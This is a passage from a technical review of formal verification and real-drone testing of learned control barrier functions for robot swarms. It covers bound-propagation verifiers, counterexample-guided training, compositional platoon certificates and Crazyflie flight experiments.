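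Nobody appears to have published an adversarial search for states where graph barriers fail. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses adversarial training to learn a barrier for a single system. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) works backwards from a collision to find the relative states from which two robots with learned policies might collide. It compares an outer estimate of this set with collisions found in random simulations. States that are in the outer estimate but did not lead to collisions in the simulations would be natural starting points for an adversarial search. However, the robots in that study imitate a hand-written avoidance rule and have no graph barrier.

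## Formal verification of neural barriers, from one robot to many

A search for collisions can refute a barrier, but it cannot prove anything about the states it did not try. A formal verifier checks every state in a given region and returns a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. Such verifiers can now handle barriers for single systems with up to four state variables. For teams, researchers have either verified only some of the conditions that a safety proof needs or worked with only a few robots.

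### The formula to prove

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the task as a single formula with two parts:

- at every safe state, either h < 0 or some allowed control gives dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,
- at every unsafe state, h < 0.

The function h is a control barrier function if h < 0 at every unsafe state and if, at every safe state with h ≥ 0, at least one allowed control satisfies the barrier inequality. A counterexample is a state that violates either condition.

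The formula only requires that a suitable control exists. The controls enter the inequality linearly, so the best control is always at a motor limit, and the verifier only has to check the controls at those limits. For GCBF+, a verifier would also have to bound the output of the policy network, both for the robot and for its neighbours.

### Bounds over a box of states

A verifier can compute a lower bound on h over a box of states without evaluating h at each of the infinitely many states inside. *Linear bound propagation* does this one layer at a time. On a limited interval, an activation function such as tanh or ReLU (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise) lies between two straight lines. Replacing every activation with its two lines gives two linear functions of the state, one below h and one above it. The lower function reaches its minimum over the box at a corner, so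 the bound is easy to compute.

Bounding dh/dt takes more work because it is the gradient of h multiplied by the rate of change of the state, and the gradient is itself a product with one factor per layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound each factor and then use a *McCormick relaxation* for the products. If a is at least a_min and b is at least b_min, then (a − a_min)(b − b_min) cannot be negative, so

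ab ≥ a_min·b + a·b_min − a_min·b_min.

The right-hand side no longer multiplies two unknowns. For nonlinear equations of motion, they use a tangent plus a bound on its error.

The verifier then compares the bounds. If h is negative throughout a safe box, or dh/dt + α(h) is non-negative throughout, the formula holds there. If h is non-negative and dh/dt + α(h) is negative, the verifier has a counterexample. When the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the box and tries again on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*. The lines fit more tightly on smaller boxes, so most boxes are eventually decided. A box may never be decided if it contains a state where the inequality holds with equality, which is another reason to train with a safety margin.

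Vertovec and colleagues split the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), always cutting the longest edge. A graphics card processes many simplices at once.

### A two-neuron barrier by hand

Suppose a robot moves along a line in front of a wall. Its distance from the wall is x, between 0 and 1.5 m, and x < 0.3 counts as a collision. The policy steers it to a parking place 0.6 m from the wall, with dx/dt = 0.6 − x. The candidate barrier is a network with two neurons,

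h(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5.

The first neuron always outputs x, because x is never negative. The second is off below x = 1 and on above it. So h = x − 0.5 up to x = 1 and h = 0.5x beyond that. Since h is negative for x < 0.5, the condition on collision states holds, and only the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 remains to be checked. Let α(h) = h.

On this interval, the input of the second neuron ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the neuron may be on or off. The slope of h is therefore between 0.5 and 1. The robot's velocity is between −0.9 and 0.1, so dh/dt is at least −0.9. Since h is at least 0, dh/dt + h is also at least −0.9. The linear bounds of Vertovec and colleagues raise this lower bound to −0.15 because they account for the robot approaching fastest where h is large. Both lower bounds are negative, so neither is enough to determine whether dh/dt + h is nonnegative on the whole interval.

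Splitting the interval at x = 1 proves the barrier condition. In the left half, the second neuron is off and dh/dt + h = (0.6 − x) + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. In the right half, it is on and dh/dt + h = 0.5·(0.6 − x) + 0.5x = 0.3. Both values are positive. At x = 1, where h has a kink, the two halves cover both slopes.

A verifier that bounds dh/dt and h separately has to split further. In the left half, the lowest dh/dt is −0.4, at x = 1, and the lowest h is 0, at x = 0.5. Their sum is −0.4, even though the two values never occur together. This verifier needs pieces no wider than 0.1 m in the left half, so it uses six pieces in total instead of two.

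If the parking place were 0.4 m from the wall, dh/dt + h would be −0.1 everywhere in the left half, so every state there would be a counterexample. At x = 0.5, for example, h is zero and the robot would still be approaching the wall at 0.1 m/s.

### Enumeration and satisfiability solvers

Splitting at the kink is a small case of exact enumeration. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, h is linear with a constant gradient, so the bounds on the network are exact. An exact verifier must check every on-off pattern that can occur. With one layer of 64 ReLUs, there are at most 2,081 patterns for two state variables and about 680,000 for four. For a robot with eight neighbours and 32 relative coordinates, the maximum is about 10¹⁹. Enumeration also does not work for smooth activations such as tanh, because the network then has no linear pieces.

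A satisfiability solver instead searches for a state that satisfies the negated formula. If it proves that no such state exists, h is verified. The solver dReal can handle tanh, sines and exponentials in the same formula, but this generality makes it slow.

Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal and their own method on the same trained networks. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2024), by Wang, Knoedler and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, compares bound propagation with a satisfiability solver during training.

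| Method | Systems | State variables | Neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation | six benchmarks | 2 to 4 | 128 to 512 | 2 s to 36 min | all verified |
| dReal | the four without control inputs | 2 or 3 | 128 to 512 | 11 and 30 min | two verified, two timed out |
| Bound propagation during training | pendulum | 2 | 36 | 20 min, with training | verified |
| Satisfiability solver during training | pendulum | 2 | 36 | 89 min, with training | not verified |

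On the two benchmarks that dReal solved, linear bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. It ran on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card. Verifying the largest network, which had 512 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest benchmark took 36 minutes because the verifier had to examine three million regions.

These results suggest that the number of state variables now limits verification more than the size of the network does. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues note that the time and memory their verifier needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The largest system in either study, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables, the same number needed to describe the relative position and velocity of two double integrators in the plane.

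### Putting the verifier in the training loop

A verifier is also useful when it rejects a network, because its counterexamples show where the network needs more training. In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, engineers train the network, run the verifier, add the counterexamples to the training data and repeat until the verifier finds none.

In the Delft experiments, the verifier ran every 20 training epochs. After 200 epochs on a fixed set of samples, the pendulum's barrier still violated its condition in parts of the state space. With counterexamples added to the samples, the barrier passed verification after 240 epochs. The verifier took 0.004 seconds per counterexample, compared with 1.34 seconds for the solver, and returned every problem area at once.

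The Delft verifier stops splitting a box once it reaches a minimum size. If the box is still undecided, the verifier treats it as a violation and adds its centre to the training data. Some of these centres may not be real violations, and training on those wastes effort, but the mistake can never lead to a false proof.

The same experiments show why a low violation rate is weaker evidence than a proof. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues also trained a barrier with an earlier method that has no verifier, and this barrier violated the barrier condition at only 13 of a million grid points. With violations this rare, a test at 10,000 random states would have about an 88% chance of missing them all.

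They also applied their method to a point robot that must drive around an obstacle. The robot is a double integrator with four state variables, and its barrier network had two layers of 256 neurons. With the barrier as a safety filter, the robot never hit the obstacle during training, but the paper does not report whether the verifier accepted the network. Covering the permitted states would take more than a billion boxes of the minimum size, compared with well under a million of the same size for the pendulum.

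Wang, Knoedler and colleagues say that the Delft method can bound the equations of motion with Taylor expansions or sampling. Sampling can miss the most extreme value in a box, so only the Taylor bounds, with their error terms, support a proof.

### Sign conditions for a swarm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use counterexamples to train a barrier for a swarm of drones. Their method, VSMANC, trains one barrier and one policy for all drones with a loss similar to that of Qin and colleagues. Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks, then looks for states where the barrier has the wrong sign. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the result as a "verified safety guarantee".

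Marabou checks three properties:

- h ≥ 0 at every starting state,
- h < 0 at every dangerous state,
- h ≥ 0 at every state that is not dangerous.

The barrier condition is not among them, and the right signs alone do not prevent collisions, as the hand-written candidate d − 2r showed.

Adding the barrier condition to the queries would not be enough. VSMANC treats the equations of motion as unknown, so Marabou has no formula for dh/dt. The barrier also receives no velocities, only the drone's own position and a grid of nearby cells, each marked 1 if a drone or obstacle occupies it and 0 otherwise. Like d − 2r, it therefore cannot satisfy the barrier condition once drones are fast enough.

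Zhang, Li and colleagues widen the danger zone to allow for bad decisions. They assume that each drone makes the worst possible move with probability β in each time step, and they choose a distance at which a collision is sufficiently unlikely. For β = 0.1 and an accepted collision probability of 0.001, their formula adds the distance a drone covers in three time steps at top speed. With their time step of 0.1 seconds and a top speed of 1 m/s, that is 0.3 m. The formula does not include braking distance, and two drones flying at each other at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² need a total of 1 m to stop.

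The second and third properties also leave no gap between dangerous and safe states. Two states just inside and just outside the border give the network almost identical inputs, yet h must be strictly negative at one and non-negative at the other. A continuous network cannot do this along the whole border, so a solver that followed the formulas exactly would keep finding counterexamples there. Zhang, Li and colleagues report safety rates after one to five rounds of retraining, but not whether Marabou found a counterexample in every round.

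Zhang, Li and colleagues use Marabou to check a smaller ReLU network trained to imitate the original, which has components that are hard to verify. They compared the two networks on 100 random states by recording where each violated the safety constraints. The best copy, with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, had an F1 score of 0.69, which means that for every ten states where both networks violated the constraints, there were about nine where only one did. A proof about the copy would therefore give little assurance about the original, and Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the copying may weaken the guarantee.

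Retraining on the counterexamples improves the policy. With 32 drones on a map of random obstacles, the safety rate (the share of time outside the danger zone, as in the 2021 paper) was 0.99 with verification-guided retraining and 0.90 without it. Counterexamples from Marabou also worked better than randomly sampled ones, with rates of 0.995 and 0.962 after five rounds of retraining in one comparison. A barrier that met all the conditions would give a rate of exactly 1. VSMANC is therefore a good way to find training examples, but it verifies at most the signs of a copied network's outputs.

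### Local checks for a platoon

The barrier condition is part of the verification in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, by Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026). Each vehicle or robot i has its own barrier h_i, which depends on its neighbourhood and has to satisfy

dh_i/dt ≥ Σ_j μ_ij·h_j.

The sum covers the robot and its neighbours, and the neighbours' weights μ_ij must be non-negative. If h_i falls to zero while every other h_j is non-negative, the right-hand side is also non-negative, so h_i cannot fall further. The whole team therefore stays safe if every robot satisfies its own inequality, without any function of the joint state. A certificate made of such local parts is called *compositional*.

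Inside the safe set, the neighbour terms make the safety condition stricter, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as a way to account for cooperation. Suppose a robot has h₁ = 0.2 and weight −1 on its own barrier, and its neighbour has h₂ = 1 and weight 0.5. The robot's barrier then has to rise by at least 0.3 per second. Without the neighbour term, it could fall by 0.2 per second.

Cooperation helps the robots reach their goals. Each robot also has a Lyapunov function V_i, which is zero at its goal and positive elsewhere, with the condition dV_i/dt ≤ Σ_j λ_ij·V_j. With the same two weights, and with V₁ = 0.1 and V₂ = 1, V₁ may rise by up to 0.4 per second. The first robot can therefore move away from its goal for a while to make room for a neighbour that still has far to go. To ensure that both eventually arrive, the matrix of the weights λ_ij must be stable, meaning all its eigenvalues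 have negative real parts.

Marabou checks these conditions with a separate query for each vehicle. If it finds a counterexample, 20 slightly perturbed copies go into the training data and training resumes. The vehicles form a platoon that follows a leader along a road, and each has two state variables, its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. With three followers, training and verification took 37 minutes on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. With six they took two hours, and with 30 and 300 they did not finish.

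The proof depends on how well a learned model matches the real vehicles. Zhou and colleagues approximate the equations of motion with neural networks and add a margin to each inequality for the time step and the model error. However, they measure the model error only on a grid of states, so the error could be larger between grid points. The verifier could avoid this problem for the platoon by using the exact equations, because the gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between two speeds and the control sets the acceleration directly.

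The printed conditions also have a problem, as in VSMANC, because they would force h_i to jump at the border of the unsafe set. They require h_i to be negative at every unsafe state and at least a small positive constant everywhere else. The queries that succeeded must have left a gap between the unsafe states and the rest, or used some other relaxation.

### From three vehicles to 300

Zhou and colleagues reuse the certificate verified for a platoon of three vehicles on platoons of 30 and 300, without verifying it again. Their theorem allows this if each vehicle in the new system corresponds to a different vehicle in the verified one, with the same equations of motion and matching neighbours. A platoon of three has too few vehicles for this, so the theorem as written covers systems of three or fewer vehicles but not the larger platoons.

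The collision part looks repairable. In a long platoon, every vehicle between the first and the last could use the networks of the verified middle vehicle. That vehicle's check would have to cover every possible state and control of the vehicles ahead and behind, including combinations that cannot occur in a platoon of three.

The goal-reaching part needs a separate argument because stability can depend on the number of vehicles. Suppose each vehicle in a line has weight −1 on its own Lyapunov function and 0.6 on those of the vehicles directly ahead and behind. For three vehicles, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights is about −0.15, so the matrix is stable. For 30, it is about 0.19, and the conditions no longer guarantee that the vehicles reach their goals. With neighbour weights below 0.5, the matrix would be stable for any number of vehicles.

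In a free-moving swarm, any two robots may become neighbours, so the theorem requires the matrix of all possible pairs to be stable. If every robot has weight −1 on itself and the same weight on all others, that weight must be below 1/(N − 1). For 1,024 robots, this is less than 0.001, which leaves the robots almost no freedom to make room for others. A sharper theorem might use the fact that a robot can have only a limited number of neighbours at one time.

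Changing neighbours are also a problem for the barrier, because h_i can jump when a robot enters sensing range. Zhou and colleagues fill empty neighbour slots with constants, as the 2023 GCBF paper does, but do not require a neighbour's influence to fall to zero at the edge of that range. Their safety proof does not cover the resulting jumps. This does not matter in a platoon, where the neighbours stay the same.

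Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on four wheeled robots driving in formation past three obstacles. Graph-based certificates kept the robots at least 0.27 m from the obstacles, compared with 0.11 m for an ordinary network. But Zhou and colleagues report verification times only for platoons. Vehicles in a platoon keep their order and cannot approach from the side, so even a complete proof for a platoon would be much easier than one for robots in open space.

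### What a graph network adds

A verifier for GCBF+ must handle attention as well as ordinary layers. The network multiplies softmax weights by messages, and both depend on the state. If a robot has twelve neighbours and every attention score can range from −1 to 1 within some box of states, each weight is between 0.012 and 0.40. If the verifier bounds the weights separately, their upper bounds add up to 4.8, although the true weights always add up to 1. To get tighter bounds, the verifier must track how the weights depend on each other or split the box many more times. Max pooling, which the 2021 method used, is easier to handle because it is piecewise linear, like ReLU.

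The graph also changes with the state. Twelve neighbours form 66 pairs, and whether the two robots in a pair sense each other affects their controls and therefore dh/dt. There are up to 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, combinations of edges, although geometry and symmetry rule out most of them. If both the barrier and the policy used the smooth factor suggested earlier for the attention weights, a neighbour at or beyond distance R would have a weight of exactly zero, and the verifier could use one graph with all the edges.

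General verifiers for graph networks are improving, but they solve a different problem from verifying barriers. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, by Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), computes a set that contains every output a network can produce when its inputs vary within given limits. The verifier represents each set of inputs by a centre and a list of directions in which the features can vary. It computes the effects of sums over neighbours and multiplications by fixed weights exactly, and approximates only the ReLUs. When a ReLU may be on or off, the verifier solves two linear programs to bound its input.

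Tumlin and colleagues' verifier supports two kinds of layer, one of which uses edge features. This is useful for swarms because the edges of a GCBF carry the relative positions. They say earlier verifiers mostly handle simpler layers, with changes in either the node features or the graph structure. They tested their method on models of electric power grids with up to 118 nodes and on protein data. However, neither kind of layer uses attention, and the method assumes a fixed graph.

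Verifying a network on a 118-node power grid is not equivalent to verifying a barrier for 118 robots. The power-grid checks test whether the output stays acceptable when the inputs vary slightly around one operating point, whereas a barrier proof has to cover the entire range of positions and velocities. In the construction that Tumlin and colleagues describe, a single coefficient also varies a given feature at all nodes together, but robots move independently. The method bounds a network's output, but a barrier verifier would also need bounds on the network's gradient, such as those of Vertovec and colleagues.

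### Difficult or impossible?

Zhang and colleagues describe verifying their GCBF+ networks as "difficult, if not impossible", and this view has some theoretical support. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. But this worst-case result does not rule out a quick proof for a particular network, and Vertovec and colleagues verified a network with 512 neurons in under three minutes.

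The number of coordinates is a more serious obstacle. In the slowest benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, their verifier checked about 1,400 regions per second. A robot with eight neighbours has 32 relative coordinates, and cutting each range in half once gives 2³² boxes, which would take 35 days to check at that speed. With twelve neighbours, the same split gives 2⁴⁸ boxes, which would take about 6,300 years. Faster hardware would help, and a good verifier settles many large boxes without splitting them. But each box takes longer to check in higher dimensions, and one cut per coordinate is rarely enough.

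The simplices used by Vertovec and colleagues would be a poor choice for 32 coordinates. The standard way of dividing a box with n coordinates into simplices produces n! of them, which is 24 for four coordinates but about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32, before any refinement.

No one appears to have published a formal verification of a trained GCBF or GCBF+ network, either for the eight robots used in training or for the thousand or more used in simulation. Zhou and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that GCBF+ "lacks formal performance verification". The largest team for which they completed their own verification without reusing a smaller certificate was the platoon of six followers.

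A proof for two robots looks feasible. For two double integrators, the verifier would have to cover four relative coordinates plus two goal coordinates for each robot, eight in total. Splitting each coordinate into ten pieces gives 100 million boxes, which would take about 20 hours to check at 1,400 per second. A third robot raises the number of coordinates to 14 and the time to more than 2,000 years. A proof for three robots, the number in the corridor example, would therefore need much tighter bounds.

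## Flights with real drones

Even a complete proof for two double integrators would apply only to a simplified model of a drone. Real drones react late, drift off course and have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ on up to eight Crazyflies, drones that weigh about 27 grams each, to see whether a policy trained on the simpler model still works in real flight.

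### From the policy to the motors

A laptop computes the controls for all the drones 50 times per second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The laptop receives every drone's position and velocity by radio. These come from a localization system with four base stations at the corners of the flight area.
2. The GCBF+ policy turns the states and goals into a target acceleration for each drone.
3. The laptop simulates a double integrator for 50 milliseconds at that acceleration, then sends the drone the resulting position and velocity, along with the acceleration, as a set point.
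4. The drone's standard onboard controller adjusts the motors to bring the drone to the set point.

Step 3 is necessary because the drone's software requires a full state as input, while the policy outputs only an acceleration. If a drone is flying at 0.5 m/s and the policy outputs a deceleration of 1 m/s², the set point is 2.4 cm ahead with a speed of 0.45 m/s. The next set point arrives 20 milliseconds later, so the drone is always tracking a state slightly ahead of it.

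The policy used in the flights was trained on double-integrator dynamics. The simulated success rates for Crazyflies come from a different policy, trained on the detailed drone model, so they don't apply to these flights.

A delay between command and acceleration could cause a barrier for double integrators to classify unsafe states as safe. In the worked example, two robots close at 1.0 m/s with 30 cm of free space. They need 25 cm to stop, so the hand-written h is positive. If each drone took 0.1 seconds to tilt before it began to brake, the pair would need 35 cm and would collide. At a closing speed of 0.2 m/s, the same delay would add only 2 cm. Flights therefore test the effect of the delay only at the speeds the drones reach.

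### Four experiments with GCBF+

In the first experiment, the drones start on a circle and each swaps places with the one opposite, so their direct routes all cross in the middle. Zhang and colleagues did this with up to eight drones. They repeated it 32 times with six drones and had no collisions.

With no collisions in 32 trials, the formula for clean runs gives an upper limit of about 9% on the probability of a collision per trial, at 95% confidence. A policy with a 5% chance of a collision per trial would still complete 32 trials without one about 19% of the time. The limit applies only to six drones swapping places in this way. Zhang and colleagues also plot the smallest distance between drones in each trial, which is more informative than a collision count because it shows how close the drones came to colliding.

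The second experiment added large static obstacles. Six drones completed all eight trials successfully, which leaves a failure probability of up to 31%.

In the third experiment, a person moved another Crazyflie, mounted on a tripod, around the flight area while the drones swapped places. Zhang and colleagues again used six drones, and all of them stayed safe. The graph barrier theorem does not cover such an obstacle, and the network does not receive its velocity. However, the obstacle was no larger or faster than the drones. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of trials, and one flight without a collision would rule out only collision probabilities above 95%.

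In the last experiment, four drones took off from four wheeled robots driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot diagonally opposite. The usual nominal controller could not follow an accelerating target, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that could. Training had used only fixed goals, and a moving goal changes the barrier function h even if no drone moves. All four drones still landed without a collision.

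### Local inputs from a central computer

Zhang and colleagues describe GCBF+ as a distributed method that can use LiDAR measurements instead of the obstacles' actual positions. The flights test only the distributed part of this claim. The policy computed each drone's control from that drone's neighbourhood alone, which was enough for all four tasks.

A single program on one laptop ran the policy for every drone. Drones that computed their own controls would act at slightly different times, using data of different ages. If the laptop failed, every drone would stop receiving commands, whereas a distributed swarm should survive the loss of one computer.

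The sensing was partly simulated as well. Crazyflies carry no LiDAR, so Zhang and colleagues used the drones' current positions to calculate where laser rays would have hit the obstacles. This tests whether the policy can avoid obstacles that it receives only as points, but not how it copes with the noise and missing measurements of a real scanner. The calculation also requires the obstacles' locations, which a drone with LiDAR should not need to know in advance.

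The drones' hardware is a large part of the reason. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a hand-written barrier on three Crazyflies and has the same problem. With their limited payload and sensing, the drones could not measure relative positions onboard, so a motion-capture system supplied ideal values instead.

Simulations suggest that real sensors and radios could greatly affect performance. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) trained a DGPPO policy for teams of drones that carry a load on cables. They then simulated teams of five with lost messages or extra LiDAR noise, 100 times per condition.

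| Disturbance | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 76.2% |
| 2% of messages lost | 72.4% |
| 5% of messages lost | 61.4% |
| LiDAR noise of 3 cm | 71.4% |
| LiDAR noise of 4.5 cm | 52.6% |

The safety rate is the share of drones that satisfy every constraint throughout a run. One constraint limits how far a drone may stray from its place around the load, so not every violation is a collision. Losing one message in twenty raised the share of drones with a violation from 24% to 39%. The GCBF+ flights could not test this effect because their drones did not send each other messages.

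### Later flights

Three later studies flew related policies on Crazyflies. In each of them, a computer on the ground again ran the policy.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called Def-MARL on real drones. Like DGPPO, Def-MARL trains a graph network to predict the worst constraint violation a drone will have from now on. Each drone aims for the lowest task cost at which the network still predicts no violation, and the method does not impose a barrier condition on this prediction.

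In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 random starts. It also succeeded from all nine starts with seven drones in the same space. The group owned only seven drones, so it could not test a larger swarm. At 95% confidence, these results are consistent with a failure probability of up to 17% for three drones and 28% for seven.

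Unlike the GCBF+ flights, the Def-MARL flights included other controllers on the same drones. Decentralized model predictive control succeeded in 10 of 16 corridor trials, even though it had the advantage of preassigned goals. If it and Def-MARL were equally good, the chance that all six failures would come from the predictive controller is below 1%. The failures show that a reasonable controller can fail the corridor task, whereas the GCBF+ trials do not show this for swapping places. The Def-MARL paper counts a collision when drones enter each other's safety radius, which is larger than the drones themselves, so the collisions in this comparison were not crashes.

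Wang, Shu and colleagues flew their HJB-GNN policy in four tasks. In the first, eight drones swapped places on a circle of radius 1 m. In the second, eight drones swapped places on a circle of radius 1.4 m among large obstacles with inward corners, where a robot can easily get stuck. In the third, eight drones avoided a static obstacle and a randomly moving one much larger than a drone. This was a harder test than the hand-moved Crazyflie, since training had included only static obstacles. In the fourth, two drones flew around a long obstacle. Every drone reached its goal without a collision.

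Wang, Shu and colleagues show one run of each task and report no repeated trials. They also did not fly GCBF+ for comparison, so their evidence that it deadlocks more often comes only from simulation. They say the policy would run in a few milliseconds on a small onboard computer such as the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, but in these flights it ran on a PC because the Crazyflies have limited computing power.

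### Drones carrying a load

The flights by Choi and colleagues differ most from the training model. Real cables can go slack, and the load can swing. The simulator is two-dimensional and uses a spring to pull each drone and the load together. To prepare the policy for the difference, they varied the springs' stiffness by a factor of six during training and used teams of three, four or five drones.

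Three drones carried the load to its goal in all ten test scenarios, five of which had obstacles in the direct path. Teams of four, five and six then each flew one easy and one hard scenario. The only failure was the hard scenario with six drones, where the load stopped 0.5 m from its goal, outside the 0.3 m tolerance. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the reward used in training rather than to a safety problem. They had removed some obstacles to make room for the larger formation.

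In a final flight, a team of five drones and a team of three carried separate loads through the same space. Each team treated the other's drones as moving obstacles, and both delivered their loads without a collision.

Choi and colleagues also prove a theorem about the difference between planned and actual positions. The policy chooses a new planned position for each drone ten times per second, and the onboard controller follows it with some error. If the error never exceeds ε, the policy can allow for it by tightening the constraint to require a planned distance of at least 2r + ε between two drones of radius r.

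The flights do not satisfy this condition. The simulations use a drone radius of 0.09 m, and the mean tracking error in most flights was 3 to 5 cm. Even with ε = 3 cm, planned positions would have to be at least 21 cm apart, but the drones flew in formation 20 cm apart. The true ε would be larger, because it must cover the worst error rather than the mean.

The proof also treats everything a drone observes as constant between two decisions, although its neighbours keep moving. A neighbour flying at 0.5 m/s would cover 5 cm in that time, as much as the tracking error.

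Choi and colleagues also multiply the policy's accelerations by 15 before computing the planned positions. They chose this factor by trial because it gave stable flight. But the barrier was trained on motion without the factor, so even if it were valid for the simulator, it might not be valid for the drones. The successful flights are evidence that the whole system works in these scenarios, but they do not confirm that the certificate is valid for real drones.

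### Eight drones in the air

None of these studies flew more than eight drones at once.

| Study | Most drones flown together | Most robots simulated | Reported failures in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GCBF+ | 8 | 1,024 | none |
| Def-MARL | 7 | 512 | none |
| Wang, Shu and colleagues, HJB-GNN | 8 | 1,024 | none |
| Choi and colleagues, DGPPO | 8, in two teams | 8 | one load short of its goal |

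For GCBF+ and HJB-GNN, the largest simulated swarm is 128 times the size of the largest real one, which is no bigger than the team used in training. Swapping places brings drones together more often than typical training scenes do, but it cannot produce neighbourhoods as crowded as those in the dense simulations.

The flights test the step from simulated to real drones, but the increase from eight robots to a thousand has been tested only in simulation. The closest any experiment has come to combining the two is the flight by Choi and colleagues, which used six drones, one more than any team in training.

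Thirty-two trials are also too few to predict the safety of a large swarm. If six drones swapping places had a 1% chance of a collision in each trial, they would complete all 32 without one about 72% of the time. But if 170 separate groups of six, or 1,020 drones, each swapped places once, the chance of at least one collision would be about 82%.
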